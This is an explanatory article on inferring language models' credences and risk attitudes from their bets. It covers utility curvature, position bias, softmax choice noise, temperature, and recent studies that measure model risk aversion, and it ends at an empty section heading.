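# Risk attitudes of language models and the inference of their credences from bets

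## What an accepted bet shows about belief

Large language models often face questions that nobody can answer with certainty, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, which player in a game is lying, or how an experiment will turn out. A researcher who wants to know how confident a model is can ask it for a percentage, or offer it a bet and record what it chooses. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using bets to measure belief in the 1920s, in his essay *Truth and Probability*, and economists and psychologists have since tried versions of the method on people. Bets are hard to interpret because the choice a person or model makes depends on the prizes as well as the chances of winning them.

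An agent's *credence* in a proposition is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the proposition is true. A *utility* measures how much an outcome is worth to an agent, and an observer has to infer it from the agent's choices. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In standard decision theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

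A lottery that pays 100 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 60 points. An agent whose utility rises in a straight line with points values this lottery the same as 60 points for sure. The sure amount that an agent values the same as a gamble is the gamble's *certainty equivalent* for that agent. If each further point adds a little less utility than the one before, the certainty equivalent falls below 60, and the agent prefers 60 sure points to the lottery. Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value is *risk aversion*. The departure of utility from a straight line is *utility curvature*, and a concave curve, which flattens as points increase, produces risk aversion.

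That lottery stated its probability, so it is a *stated-probability lottery*. An *event bet* does not state one. For example, it might pay 100 points if a certain patient has kidney disease, and the model must judge how likely that is. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Only event bets can reveal what a model believes about the world, but they are also the bets in which its beliefs are hard to separate from its values.

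Whether a language model has inner states that deserve the names "credence" and "utility" is an open question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) contrast a mentalist reading, in which credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour, with a behaviourist one, in which a theorist derives them from a consistent pattern of choices. They find the evidence for mental credences in language models inconclusive. Here, the two words mean only whatever numbers best account for a model's choices. This definition avoids the philosophical question but doesn't make the numbers easier to measure, because two different pairs of them can account for the same choices equally well.

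### How an answer becomes a choice

A model receives a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the prompt offers option A, a bet on some event, and option B, a guaranteed number of points, the researcher's script looks for the letter in the reply and records it as the model's choice. Researchers discard replies with no readable choice, sometimes many of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, and kept a case only if all sixteen answers were readable. For Llama 3.1 70B on games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, that left 63% of the cases.

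Because a model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield different choices. Researchers can repeat the question in fresh conversations, so that no earlier answer influences a later one, and count how often the model makes each choice. These frequencies depend partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draw is, and Keeling and Street treat this as a distortion in any attempt to infer credences from them. For example, if a model chooses between two options with a single letter and picks the ticket with probability 0.7 at temperature 1, that probability rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5. But a model that picks each option half the time at one of these temperatures also does so at the other, so the sure amount at which choices divide evenly is a more useful measure than the frequency at any single price.

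The payoffs are usually points that exist only in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder offered bets that gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event occurred and lost one point if it did not. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked a fictional currency on whether other models would answer a question correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that language models "can't actually receive payment" and that it is unclear whether they would care about money even if they could.

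### The 36-point ticket

Let a ticket pay 100 points if some event E occurs and nothing otherwise. A researcher offers a model the choice between this ticket and a sure amount, and raises the sure amount step by step. The model takes the ticket while the sure amount is below 36 and takes the sure amount once it is above 36. In other words, it will give up as much as 36 points for the ticket. The simple inference to its credence runs like this:

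1. The switching point is the ticket's certainty equivalent, so the ticket and 36 sure points are exactly as good as each other to this model.
2. The model ranks options by their expected utility.
3. A given number of points has the same utility whether or not E occurs.
4. Utility is a straight line in points.
5. Therefore the model's credence in E is 0.36.

The argument is valid, and the straight line does a great deal of work in it. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives the general formula behind it. If an agent finds a middling outcome *m* exactly as good as a gamble that yields a better outcome *b* if E occurs and a worse outcome *w* if not, then

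credence in E = (u(*m*) − u(*w*)) / (u(*b*) − u(*w*)),

where u is the agent's utility function. For the ticket this is (u(36) − u(0)) / (u(100) − u(0)). The first three premises deliver that fraction and nothing more. It comes to 36/100 only for an agent like Neth's Alice, who cares about money alone and values it linearly.

Suppose instead that utility is the square root of points. The prize of 100 points then has a utility of 10, and 0 points has a utility of 0. An agent with this utility and a credence of 0.6 in E gives the ticket an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A sure 36 points also has a utility of 6, so this agent also switches at 36 points. It makes the same choices between the ticket and any sure amount as the agent with straight-line utility and a credence of 0.36, even though it takes E to be more likely than not and the other agent takes E to be unlikely.

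Changing the size of the prize does not help distinguish the two agents. For the agent with square-root utility and credence 0.6, a ticket with a 50-point prize is worth (0.6 × √50)², or 18 points, and a ticket with a 1,000-point prize is worth 360. The value is always 36% of the prize, which is exactly what the other agent pays. A researcher could not tell the two agents apart even from a million noise-free choices of this form.

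The same arithmetic works for other utility curves. If utility is points raised to a power *a*, the price of the 100-point ticket is 100 × *p*^(1/*a*), where *p* is the credence. The table lists the price in points for three credences. Dividing an entry by 100 gives the credence that would result from the simple inference.

| True credence in E | Straight line (*a* = 1) | Mildly concave (*a* = 0.8) | Square root (*a* = 0.5) | Mildly convex (*a* = 1.25) |
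|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 53 | 36 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 88 | 81 | 92 |

In these cases, mild curvature shifts the inferred credence by at most 0.08. Square-root utility can shift it much more, because it squares the credence, so 0.5 comes out as 0.25. The proportional error is largest for unlikely events, and a credence of 0.05 comes out as 0.0025, a twentieth of its true size. This error matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model gives a small but real chance to some event.

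Conversely, a price of 36 points fits a credence of 0.77 if *a* is 0.25 and a credence of 0.13 if *a* is 2. With a suitable utility curve, it fits any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these curves are extreme (a credence of 0.9 needs an *a* of about 0.1), and it might be reasonable to rule them out, but doing so requires evidence about the model's utility that the ticket doesn't provide.

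### What else the price depends on

All these figures assume that the agent considers only the points in the bet. If the agent with square-root utility and credence 0.6 instead has a balance of 1,000 points, buys the ticket out of that balance, and has utility equal to the square root of the total, it will pay up to about 59 points. That is almost what an agent with straight-line utility and the same credence would pay, because the square-root curve is nearly straight over a range of 100 points so far from zero. People at least have a definite amount of money, but a model betting imaginary points may have no balance unless the prompt supplies one. A researcher who fits a curve still has to choose a starting balance.

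The form of the payment matters too. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the Brier score, a rule that pays for forecasts, an agent that announces a credence *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. An agent with straight-line utility does best by announcing its actual credence. An agent with square-root utility and credence 0.6 does best by announcing about 0.58. This distortion is far smaller than the one the ticket produces with the same utility curve. Estimating the error in an inferred credence therefore requires knowing the bet's payoffs as well as the model's risk aversion.

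Another ticket, which pays 100 points if E does *not* occur, would separate the two agents from before. The agent with straight-line utility has a credence of 0.64 in not-E and would pay 64 points for the ticket, while the agent with square-root utility has a credence of 0.4 and would pay 16. The first agent's prices for the two tickets add up to 100 and the second's add up to 52, although the two tickets together always pay 100. The lower total is evidence of curved utility if we assume that the agent's credences in E and not-E sum to 1. Without that assumption, an agent with straight-line utility and incoherent credences of 0.36 and 0.16 would pay the same 36 and 16.

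The trade-off applies to much more than tickets. Helzner explains that when an agent chooses among uncertain options, its beliefs and utilities affect the choice only through each option's expected utility, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. The offset is exact for the ticket and approximate in his models, which have several outcomes and many options. It is close enough that, in his simulations, realistic amounts of data gave only imprecise estimates of the agent's beliefs and utilities, even though the same data gave a quite precise estimate of how sensitive its choices were to expected utility.

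Like curvature in the utility function, loss aversion and probability weighting can push betting odds away from credence. A loss-averse agent gives more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, while an agent who weights probabilities treats a probability in choice as if it were some other number. Neth illustrates probability weighting with Bob, who values money linearly and knows that a coin is fair, but will pay only 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads. The simple inference would give Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads. In Neth's words, betting odds are "the *joint product* of subjective probability and attitude towards risk".

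### Reading real bets

Smolin and Wilder raise the case of a model that puts an event at 60% and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. At that credence, a bet that gains two points or loses one is worth 0.8 points on average, and an agent whose utility is linear in points should accept at any credence above one third. The refusal does not necessarily show that the model lacks a coherent belief, because a risk-averse agent with the same credence may also refuse. For example, an agent might own a single point and have a utility equal to its total raised to the power 0.4. Keeping the point has a utility of 1. Accepting leaves the agent with three points or none, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 3^0.4, or about 0.93, so it refuses.

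Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision to models as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder take no stance on whether this is irrational, and note that risk aversion could rationalise it. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models, which is some reason to trust a strong model's point bets more than a weak one's, at least for small stakes in prompts like theirs.

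Inferring credences from stakes takes more caution than inferring them from yes-or-no bets. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and bets under 1,000 coins about 74% of the time, so larger stakes went with better forecasts. But the credence we can infer from a stake depends on the agent's utility function. Suppose a correct bet wins an amount equal to the stake and a wrong one loses the stake. An agent with linear utility then stakes everything whenever its credence is above 0.5, whether it is 0.6 or 0.99. At a credence of 0.6, an agent with square-root utility does best to stake about 38% of its coins, and one with logarithmic utility, which is more concave, does best to stake 20%. Under these terms, stakes that rise gradually with confidence would suggest either concave utility or a habit of matching big numbers to confident answers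 that has little to do with winning coins. The 74% and 99% are also accuracy rates, and a model can be right more or less often than its credences suggest.

### The assumption about money

Economists who elicit beliefs from people usually assume that people want more money, and they often pay in cash to make that assumption more plausible. This is hardly controversial for human subjects, who can spend what they win. But the assumption is too weak to support the simple inference, because it implies only that utility rises with money and leaves the shape of the utility curve open. The agent with square-root utility wants more points, just as the agent with linear utility does.

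For a language model, even the weaker assumption needs an argument. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, call the assumption of a specific utility for such a model "strong and hard to justify", and add that it is difficult to incentivise a model credibly in a simulation. They leave the model's utility unspecified and test whether its stated probabilities and its actions are consistent under any utility. Their caution seems right. A model may treat the points in a prompt as a score to maximise, or it may give the answer that a prudent person would give in a story about gambling. Either could yield a steady switching point at 36, and an observer could fit a utility curve to both. But in the second case the curve might describe the prudent person in the story, and a prompt that called for a bolder character might change the price without changing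 how likely the model takes E to be.

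## Removing position bias and choice noise before reading any bet

A switching point is informative only if the model's choices respond to what the options offer. Language models also tend to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label, which is called *position bias*, and their choices are partly random. Either effect can move a switching point while the model's credence and utility stay the same. A researcher can measure both effects without knowing what the model believes.

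Suppose every prompt offers the sure amount first, as option A, and the ticket second, as option B. A model that tends to pick the first option, or to answer "A", will take the sure amount more often than its preferences alone would lead it to, and will look risk-averse. If the ticket always came first, the same tendency would make the model look risk-seeking.

### Averaging over the two orders

A model might choose the sure amount 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 70% becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and 50% becomes 0. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, averaging the two figures cancels it and gives 0.42, which converts back to about a 60% chance of choosing the sure amount. The effect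 of position is half the difference between the two figures, which is also 0.42 here, so the model would pick the first of two identical options about 60% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, make the same correction by presenting every pair of options in both orders. A plain average of 70% and 50% would also have given 60%, but the plain and log-odds averages diverge when one rate is extreme. For rates of 99% and 50%, the plain average is about 75% and the log-odds average is 91%. The plain average estimates how often the model takes the sure amount when the order is random, and the log-odds average estimates how often it would do so with no position effect. Both give the same switching point, because both average to 50% when the model finds the two options equally good.

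A position habit moves the switching point further when the model responds less strongly to points. Suppose a model values a ticket at 60 points, and each extra sure point raises the log-odds of taking the sure amount by 0.05. If the sure amount always comes first, a position effect of 0.42 lowers the switching point by about 8 points, to 52. If each extra point adds only 0.02, the switching point falls by 21 points, to 39. A researcher who used only that order could then mistake a model with linear utility and a credence of 0.6 for one with a credence of 0.39, or for one with a utility curve nearly as concave as the square root.

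Averaging over the two orders can also hide complete position bias. A model that always picks the first option takes the sure amount 100% of the time in one order and never in the other, so its average is 50% at every price, which looks like indifference. Studies should report the rates for each order as well as the average.

### How strong the habit can be

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotel rooms in New York, each in two orders and at temperature 0. Five models picked the first-listed option at least 88% of the time, whatever the hotels were like: Llama 3.2 1B (100%), Mistral 7B (99.5%), Qwen3 0.6B (98.5%), and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (88.2% each). All five are small models with openly available weights. A check for invalid answers would have missed the problem, because every reply in the two-hotel tasks was readable.

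Kireyev then ran the five models again at temperature 0.7. Four still took the first option between 89% and 99% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52%, but a statistical model of its choices had a pseudo-R² of only 0.03, which means that the hotels' attributes explained almost nothing about them. Raising the temperature had replaced its position bias with noise, and we can't infer the model's preferences from either.

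The other 23 models did respond to the hotels, and Kireyev accounted for their milder position biases by adding a constant for the first-listed option to the choice model. These biases differed in direction. Several Qwen3 models chose the first option only about 20% of the time, while Mistral-Nemo 12B chose it 81% of the time.

A harder test is to offer two identical options. Buchanan and Foster did this with 170 investment portfolios and read the probabilities of the two answers directly in seven open-weight models. Four of the models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one answer. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42, although in PriceBench it consistently chose the first option. The strength of position bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so researchers have to measure it in the same prompts they use for the bets.

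Buchanan and Foster regard this bias between identical portfolios as economically harmless, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. That is reasonable for delegated investment, but the bias matters when inferring credences. The switching point used to measure a credence is by definition where the model values two options about equally, so position influences the choice most there.

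### Separating place from letter

In PriceBench, the first hotel is always called option A, so swapping the hotels changes both the position and the letter of each one. The correction removes the combined effect of position and letter, which is enough for estimating preferences, but it can't show which of the two matters. Shuffling the order while the labels stay attached to the options would not be enough, because a sure amount that is always called A keeps the advantage of its letter.

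Crossing the two fixes this and takes four versions of each prompt. The table shows made-up rates at which a model chooses the sure amount in each version.

| | Sure amount labelled A | Sure amount labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount listed first | 77% | 65% |
| Sure amount listed second | 55% | 40% |

The average of the four log-odds converts to 60%. Being listed first adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, and being labelled A adds about 0.3. A researcher who shuffled the order but always labelled the sure amount A would use only the left-hand column and get 67%.

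Language models have shown both effects. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Instant to pick three items from lists of letters or numbers. Both models favoured certain positions and, separately, certain letters, though their patterns differed. Those models are now obsolete, but more recently Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen tokens and found no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that position mattered more than letter in their prompts.

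The number of possible orders grows quickly with longer menus, such as a list of five prices. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in models that grade texts by choosing from a list of scores. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with human graders about two-thirds as much as using ten, and using five improved it about 85% as much. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first score in the list and Gemma-3-27B the last, so a correction estimated on one model shouldn't be applied to another. Bets may need a different number of orders, since betting is a different task from grading.

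### The softmax choice rule

Even after correction for position, a model's choices do not switch cleanly from one option to the other at a single price. The usual way to describe this is the *softmax* rule. If option *i* has expected utility V*ᵢ*, the probability of choosing it is

P(*i*) = exp(αV*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(αV*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The parameter α is the *choice sensitivity*, which measures how sharply choices follow differences in expected utility. With two options, the log-odds of choosing the first are simply α times its advantage in expected utility.

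For example, let 0 points have a utility of 0 and 100 points a utility of 1, with utility rising linearly between them. If the agent has a credence of 0.6 that a ticket will pay 100 points rather than nothing, the ticket is worth 0.6 to it, and a sure 50 points is worth 0.5. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. It picks the ticket 62% of the time at α = 5, 88% of the time at α = 20, and almost always as α grows further. The credence and the utility function are the same throughout, so we can't infer either from the 62% until we know α.

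Choice sensitivity, α, is easy to confuse with sampling temperature. To sample a token, the program divides each candidate's raw score by the temperature and then converts the results into probabilities. If the answer is a single letter and its score rises by κ for each unit of expected utility, then α equals κ divided by the temperature. The researcher sets the temperature but has to estimate κ, which depends on the model and the prompt. Halving the temperature doubles α without changing the model's credences or utilities.

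This simple relation does not hold across many different prompts. At temperature 0 a model should give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, but those answers need not follow expected utility. Kireyev ran the whole main test at temperature 0, yet the hotels' attributes explained almost none of Phi-2 2.7B's choices. Raising the temperature does not always weaken the fit, either. Gemma3 4B's choices followed price more closely at temperature 0.7 than at 0.

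### How noise passes for a risk attitude

Random choice pulls every choice rate towards 50%, which can look like caution or boldness depending on the options offered. If every gamble in a study has a higher expected value than the sure amount beside it, random picks can only add to the count of cautious choices, whereas if the sure amounts are always higher, they add to the count of bold ones.

Price lists have the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a researcher offers a ticket that pays 100 points if an event happens against ten sure amounts (5, 15, 25, ..., 95), and infers the certainty equivalent from the number of sure amounts the agent takes. An agent with linear utility and a credence of 0.2 in the event should take the eight amounts above 20. If it instead chooses at random 40% of the time, it takes 6.8 of the ten on average, which gives a certainty equivalent of 32 and makes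 it look risk-seeking. With a credence of 0.8, it takes 3.2 instead of 2, which gives 68 and makes it look risk-averse.

A researcher who reads these prices as credences would get 0.32 and 0.68 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. Noise alone can thus make an agent appear to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. The prices shift towards the middle of the list, so the amount of distortion depends on the list's range. A list centred on 20 would have produced no error for the first ticket.

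The price at which choices divide evenly is more robust. In this example the agent takes the sure amount 80% of the time at every price above its true value and 20% of the time at every price below it, so its majority choice still switches at the true value. A softmax model fitted to the same choices estimates both α and the switching point. Both methods assume that errors are equally likely in both directions, so position bias has to be removed first.

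### Comparing noise and risk aversion across menus

Economists studying human choices identified two problems with fitting α. According to Helzner, Wilcox argued in 2011 that choice sensitivities from different menus are comparable only if the utilities are put on a common scale within each menu. Suppose an agent has linear utility in points and chooses a 60% chance of 100 points over a sure 50 in 62% of cases. If we multiply all the amounts by ten and keep α the same, the softmax rule predicts that the agent will choose the gamble over 99% of the time. If it still chooses the gamble 62% of the time, it will seem to have become ten times less sensitive, even though it treats the two menus alike. Setting the utility of the worst outcome in each menu to 0 and the best to 1 removes the discrepancy.

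The other problem affects estimates of risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester showed in 2018 that, in common versions of the softmax model, a more risk-averse agent can be *less* likely to choose the safe option. A standard utility function in economics is x^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*), where *r* measures risk aversion, 0 is a straight line and the formula becomes ln x at *r* = 1. Let the choice be between a sure 40 points and equal chances of 10 and 100, and hold α at 10. The model then predicts the following:

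| Risk aversion *r* | Chance of choosing the sure 40 points |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 58% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 51% |

As *r* grows, this formula shrinks all differences in utility towards zero, and under the softmax rule small differences produce nearly even choices. A choice rate of 57% or 58% therefore fits both a mildly and a strongly risk-averse agent. Rescaling the menu's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also fixes the problem in this example, because the safe option's advantage then keeps growing with *r*. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a utility formula in which the difference between two options changes linearly with the risk parameter. Readers should check how a study scaled utility before comparing its measure of a model's risk aversion with another study's.

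### What happened when temperature changed

Helzner tested whether sampling temperature alters choice sensitivity, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, modeled on the economist Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, they chose between gambles on drawing balls from urns, some with partly unknown contents. Each model did each task at five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude. At each temperature, it made about 300 choices, covering roughly 100 problems that were each presented three times with the options in different positions.

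The table shows how much α changed for each one-unit rise in temperature. Given the fitted model, each 90% interval contains the true slope with 90% probability.

| Model and task | Estimated slope | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
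| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's choices became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated sensitivity, α, fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend; on insurance they were about 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55. Temperature may still have affected Claude, because Helzner calculates that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it could have missed a decline as steep as GPT-4o's. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

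If α were simply κ divided by the temperature, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would have cut GPT-4o's α to a fifth. On the urns, it fell by only about half, from 107 to 52. Much of what the softmax model counts as noise must therefore come from something other than sampling the final token. One possible source is the experiment's design, in which GPT-4o first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments. Temperature could affect either stage, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

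Position bias could also explain a low α, because the softmax model in this experiment has no separate term for an option's position. Varying the options' positions keeps this bias from favouring any one of them, but answers that change with the order still look like low sensitivity. A dislike of unknown odds can also lower α, or it can show up as pessimistic beliefs about the urns. A low α is therefore weak evidence that a language model chooses carelessly.

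### Sampling answers or reading token probabilities

There are two ways to find out how often a model would choose each option. The first, repeated sampling, works with any model but needs many calls. With 100 draws in each order, the rates of 70% and 50% from the earlier example would have margins of error of about 9 and 10 percentage points. If all 100 draws give the same letter, the log-odds have no finite estimate, and that letter's true probability could be anything above about 97%.

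For a model with open weights, a researcher can instead read the probability of each letter from a single run. This removes sampling error and can distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The temperature setting doesn't matter either, because the raw scores are available before the program applies it. The letter A may have separate tokens with and without a leading space, and Buchanan and Foster add the probabilities of such variants. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not valid answers. The researcher still needs the swapped versions of the prompt, because each exact probability applies only to one wording and order.

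The greater limitation is that the probability of the first token describes an immediate answer, and a model may choose differently if it reasons first. When Kireyev had five models reason in writing before choosing a hotel, all five put a lower dollar value on a better review score. For Phi-4 Mini, the value of one extra point on a ten-point scale fell from $1,020 to $147. To measure how a model with open weights bets after reasoning, a researcher can sample many lines of reasoning, read the letter probabilities at the end of each, and average them.

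Some providers fix the temperature of their reasoning models and do not reveal token probabilities. Researchers must then rely on repeated sampling, but they can still measure a switching point without serious difficulty. They can run the whole prompt many times in fresh conversations, divide the runs equally among the four combinations of place and letter, and spread them over a range of prices around the likely switching point. A choice model with terms for place and letter then gives the switching point and α together. The language model's version and any reasoning-effort setting need to stay the same throughout, since either might change α.

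It also helps to include a few choices with an obvious answer, such as 60 sure points against 50. Frequent errors on these would suggest misread prompts or careless answers, but a perfect score does not rule out noise in closer decisions. Under the softmax rule, temperature does not change the switching point, so a researcher can compare the switching points of two models run at different temperatures. A difference in their choice sensitivities, however, may be due only to the temperatures.

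## Measuring risk aversion with lotteries of stated probability

After a researcher corrects for position bias and noise, the price of an event bet still depends on two unknowns, the model's credence and its utility function. A lottery with a stated probability removes the first unknown. If the prompt gives a ticket a 60% chance of paying 100 points, the model's price for it shows how the model values points, and the researcher can use that to interpret the event bet. Of the two agents who both paid 36 points for the event ticket, the one with straight-line utility pays 60 points for this lottery and the one with square-root utility pays 36.

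This works only if the model treats the stated 60% as 60%, without probability weighting, and values points the same way in both bets. Experiments on current models give good reason to doubt the second condition.

### Price lists, certainty equivalents and fitted choices

In 2002, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known procedure for people. Their list has ten rows, each offering a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points with each row. An agent whose utility is linear in money takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches. If utility is money raised to a power *a*, an agent who takes the safer lottery six times has an *a* between 0.32 and 0.59, so a single list places agents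 only within fairly wide ranges of *a*.

The certainty-equivalent procedure keeps the gamble fixed and varies a sure amount. If a lottery pays X with stated probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and the agent switches at a sure amount *c*, then

*a* = ln *p* / ln(*c*/X).

If a model switches from a 60% chance of 100 points to a sure amount once that amount reaches 36 points, the exponent of its power utility function is ln 0.6 / ln 0.36 = 0.5, so its utility is the square root of the points.

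Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times, for 550 choices per version of the test. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, which gives an *a* of 0.71. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which gives 0.93, a slight concavity. Mikaelson and colleagues are still right to count this as perfect risk neutrality, because the sure amounts were whole tokens. An agent with linear utility that takes the sure 10 in a tie switches somewhere between 9 and 10, and the fit places the switch halfway between them.

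Such data can't distinguish a straight line from any *a* down to 0.87. A researcher who used them to interpret a 36-point event ticket could therefore place the credence anywhere from 0.36 to 0.41. Smaller steps near the gamble's expected value would narrow the range. With only 50/50 gambles, the researcher also can't tell curved utility from distorted probability, because an agent with straight-line utility that treated 0.5 as 0.38 would also have switched at 7.57.

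A third procedure collects choices from many pairs of options and fits a utility function to all of them. Buchanan and Foster described each option as a portfolio with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (how widely returns spread around their average), both in percent. They assumed a quadratic utility of *x* − β*x*² for a return of *x*, which makes a portfolio's expected utility μ − β(μ² + σ²). The utility function is a straight line when β is zero, and a positive β means risk aversion.

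The sample question compares a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 12% expected return and a 20% standard deviation. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 7 points higher, and its μ² + σ² is 419 higher, so an agent prefers it if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. Other pairs have different break-even values, so choices across hundreds of pairs can be used to estimate β quite precisely.

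Because choices are noisy, Buchanan and Foster estimate β together with the choice sensitivity. When they can see only a model's answers, they use *maximum likelihood*, which picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimate a sensitivity of 0.284 and a β of 0.005, which imply that it would take the riskier portfolio in the sample question about 80% of the time. For models with open weights, they fit the same formula directly to the scores of the answer letters.

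### Estimates from GPT-3 to current models

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz included choices between described gambles and judged the model's decisions decent. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo measured certainty equivalents in 56 settings, with 100 answers for each. They first required each model to switch consistently from one option to the other as the sure amount changed. Seven of the nine models failed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

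GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the screening step. For gains, Ross and colleagues fitted a power curve alongside a curve for probability weighting, and found both models less risk-averse than people in the classic experiments. These models are now obsolete, but the screening is still worth copying because a regression will produce a curvature estimate even for a model with no switching point.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, which had to answer in a single token without reasoning first. The study used up to 680 pairs of portfolios for the seven open-weight models, and 400 pairs with 20 answers in each order for the five commercial ones. All twelve came out risk-averse. The estimates of β ranged from 0.003 for two Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, with the commercial models between 0.004 and 0.007.

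Those small numbers correspond to large differences in behaviour. For a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, an agent with the β of Qwen3 8B would accept a rise in the standard deviation to 30% if the expected return rose to 6.6%. An agent with Ministral's β would require an expected return of about 12%.

Quadratic utility accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores on the main set of menus. On menus drawn at random it accounted for only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of β changed little. Part of the drop occurred because Buchanan and Foster chose the main menus for their strong contrasts. The quadratic curve is also implausible at high returns. Utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β), so an agent with Ministral's β would prefer a return of 44% to one of 60%. Some of the portfolios had standard deviations of 55%, so returns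 of 60% were well within their range.

Mikaelson and colleagues found much less risk aversion. In both of their tests, a risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent of the 20-token gamble rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models (GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06), but every GPT-5.6 model was within half a token of neutrality. In a separate test of nine models from eight developers, the certainty equivalents when the tokens were the model's own ranged from 9.10 for Claude Opus 5 to 10.44 for Llama 4 Maverick.

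### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Qwen3 8B. Buchanan and Foster found it risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues measured its certainty equivalent at 9.50 tokens, and in gambles over dollars it stayed within 4% of expected value at every stake from $10 to $10 million.

The models in Buchanan and Foster's main test chose without reasoning first, but that doesn't explain much of their risk aversion either. When Buchanan and Foster had four open-weight models explain themselves before choosing, all four remained risk-averse. The estimate of β fell in two of them and rose in the other two, including Qwen3 8B (from 0.0031 to 0.0039).

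The task looks more important. Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote realistic stories around their gambles. In one, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a fund with a certain return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in this story but close to risk-neutral in nearly every other. Buchanan and Foster's prompt also asks for a financial portfolio, and it gives a standard deviation instead of probabilities. Investment writing often warns about volatility, and a model may repeat that advice without having any particular utility curve for points.

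The fitted form and the size of the steps exaggerate the disagreement. If one token counts as one percentage point of return, an agent with Qwen3 8B's β would value the 20-token gamble at 9.7 tokens. On a list of whole tokens, it would switch between 9 and 10, as a risk-neutral agent would. The same curve could therefore count as "risk-averse" in one study and "risk-neutral" in the other. An agent with Ministral's β would value the gamble at 8.6 tokens, and the token test would detect its risk aversion.

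The task may not explain all of the difference between the two studies' results, because the commercial models in the portfolio study were also older than most of the models in the token study.

### Whether there is a utility function to estimate

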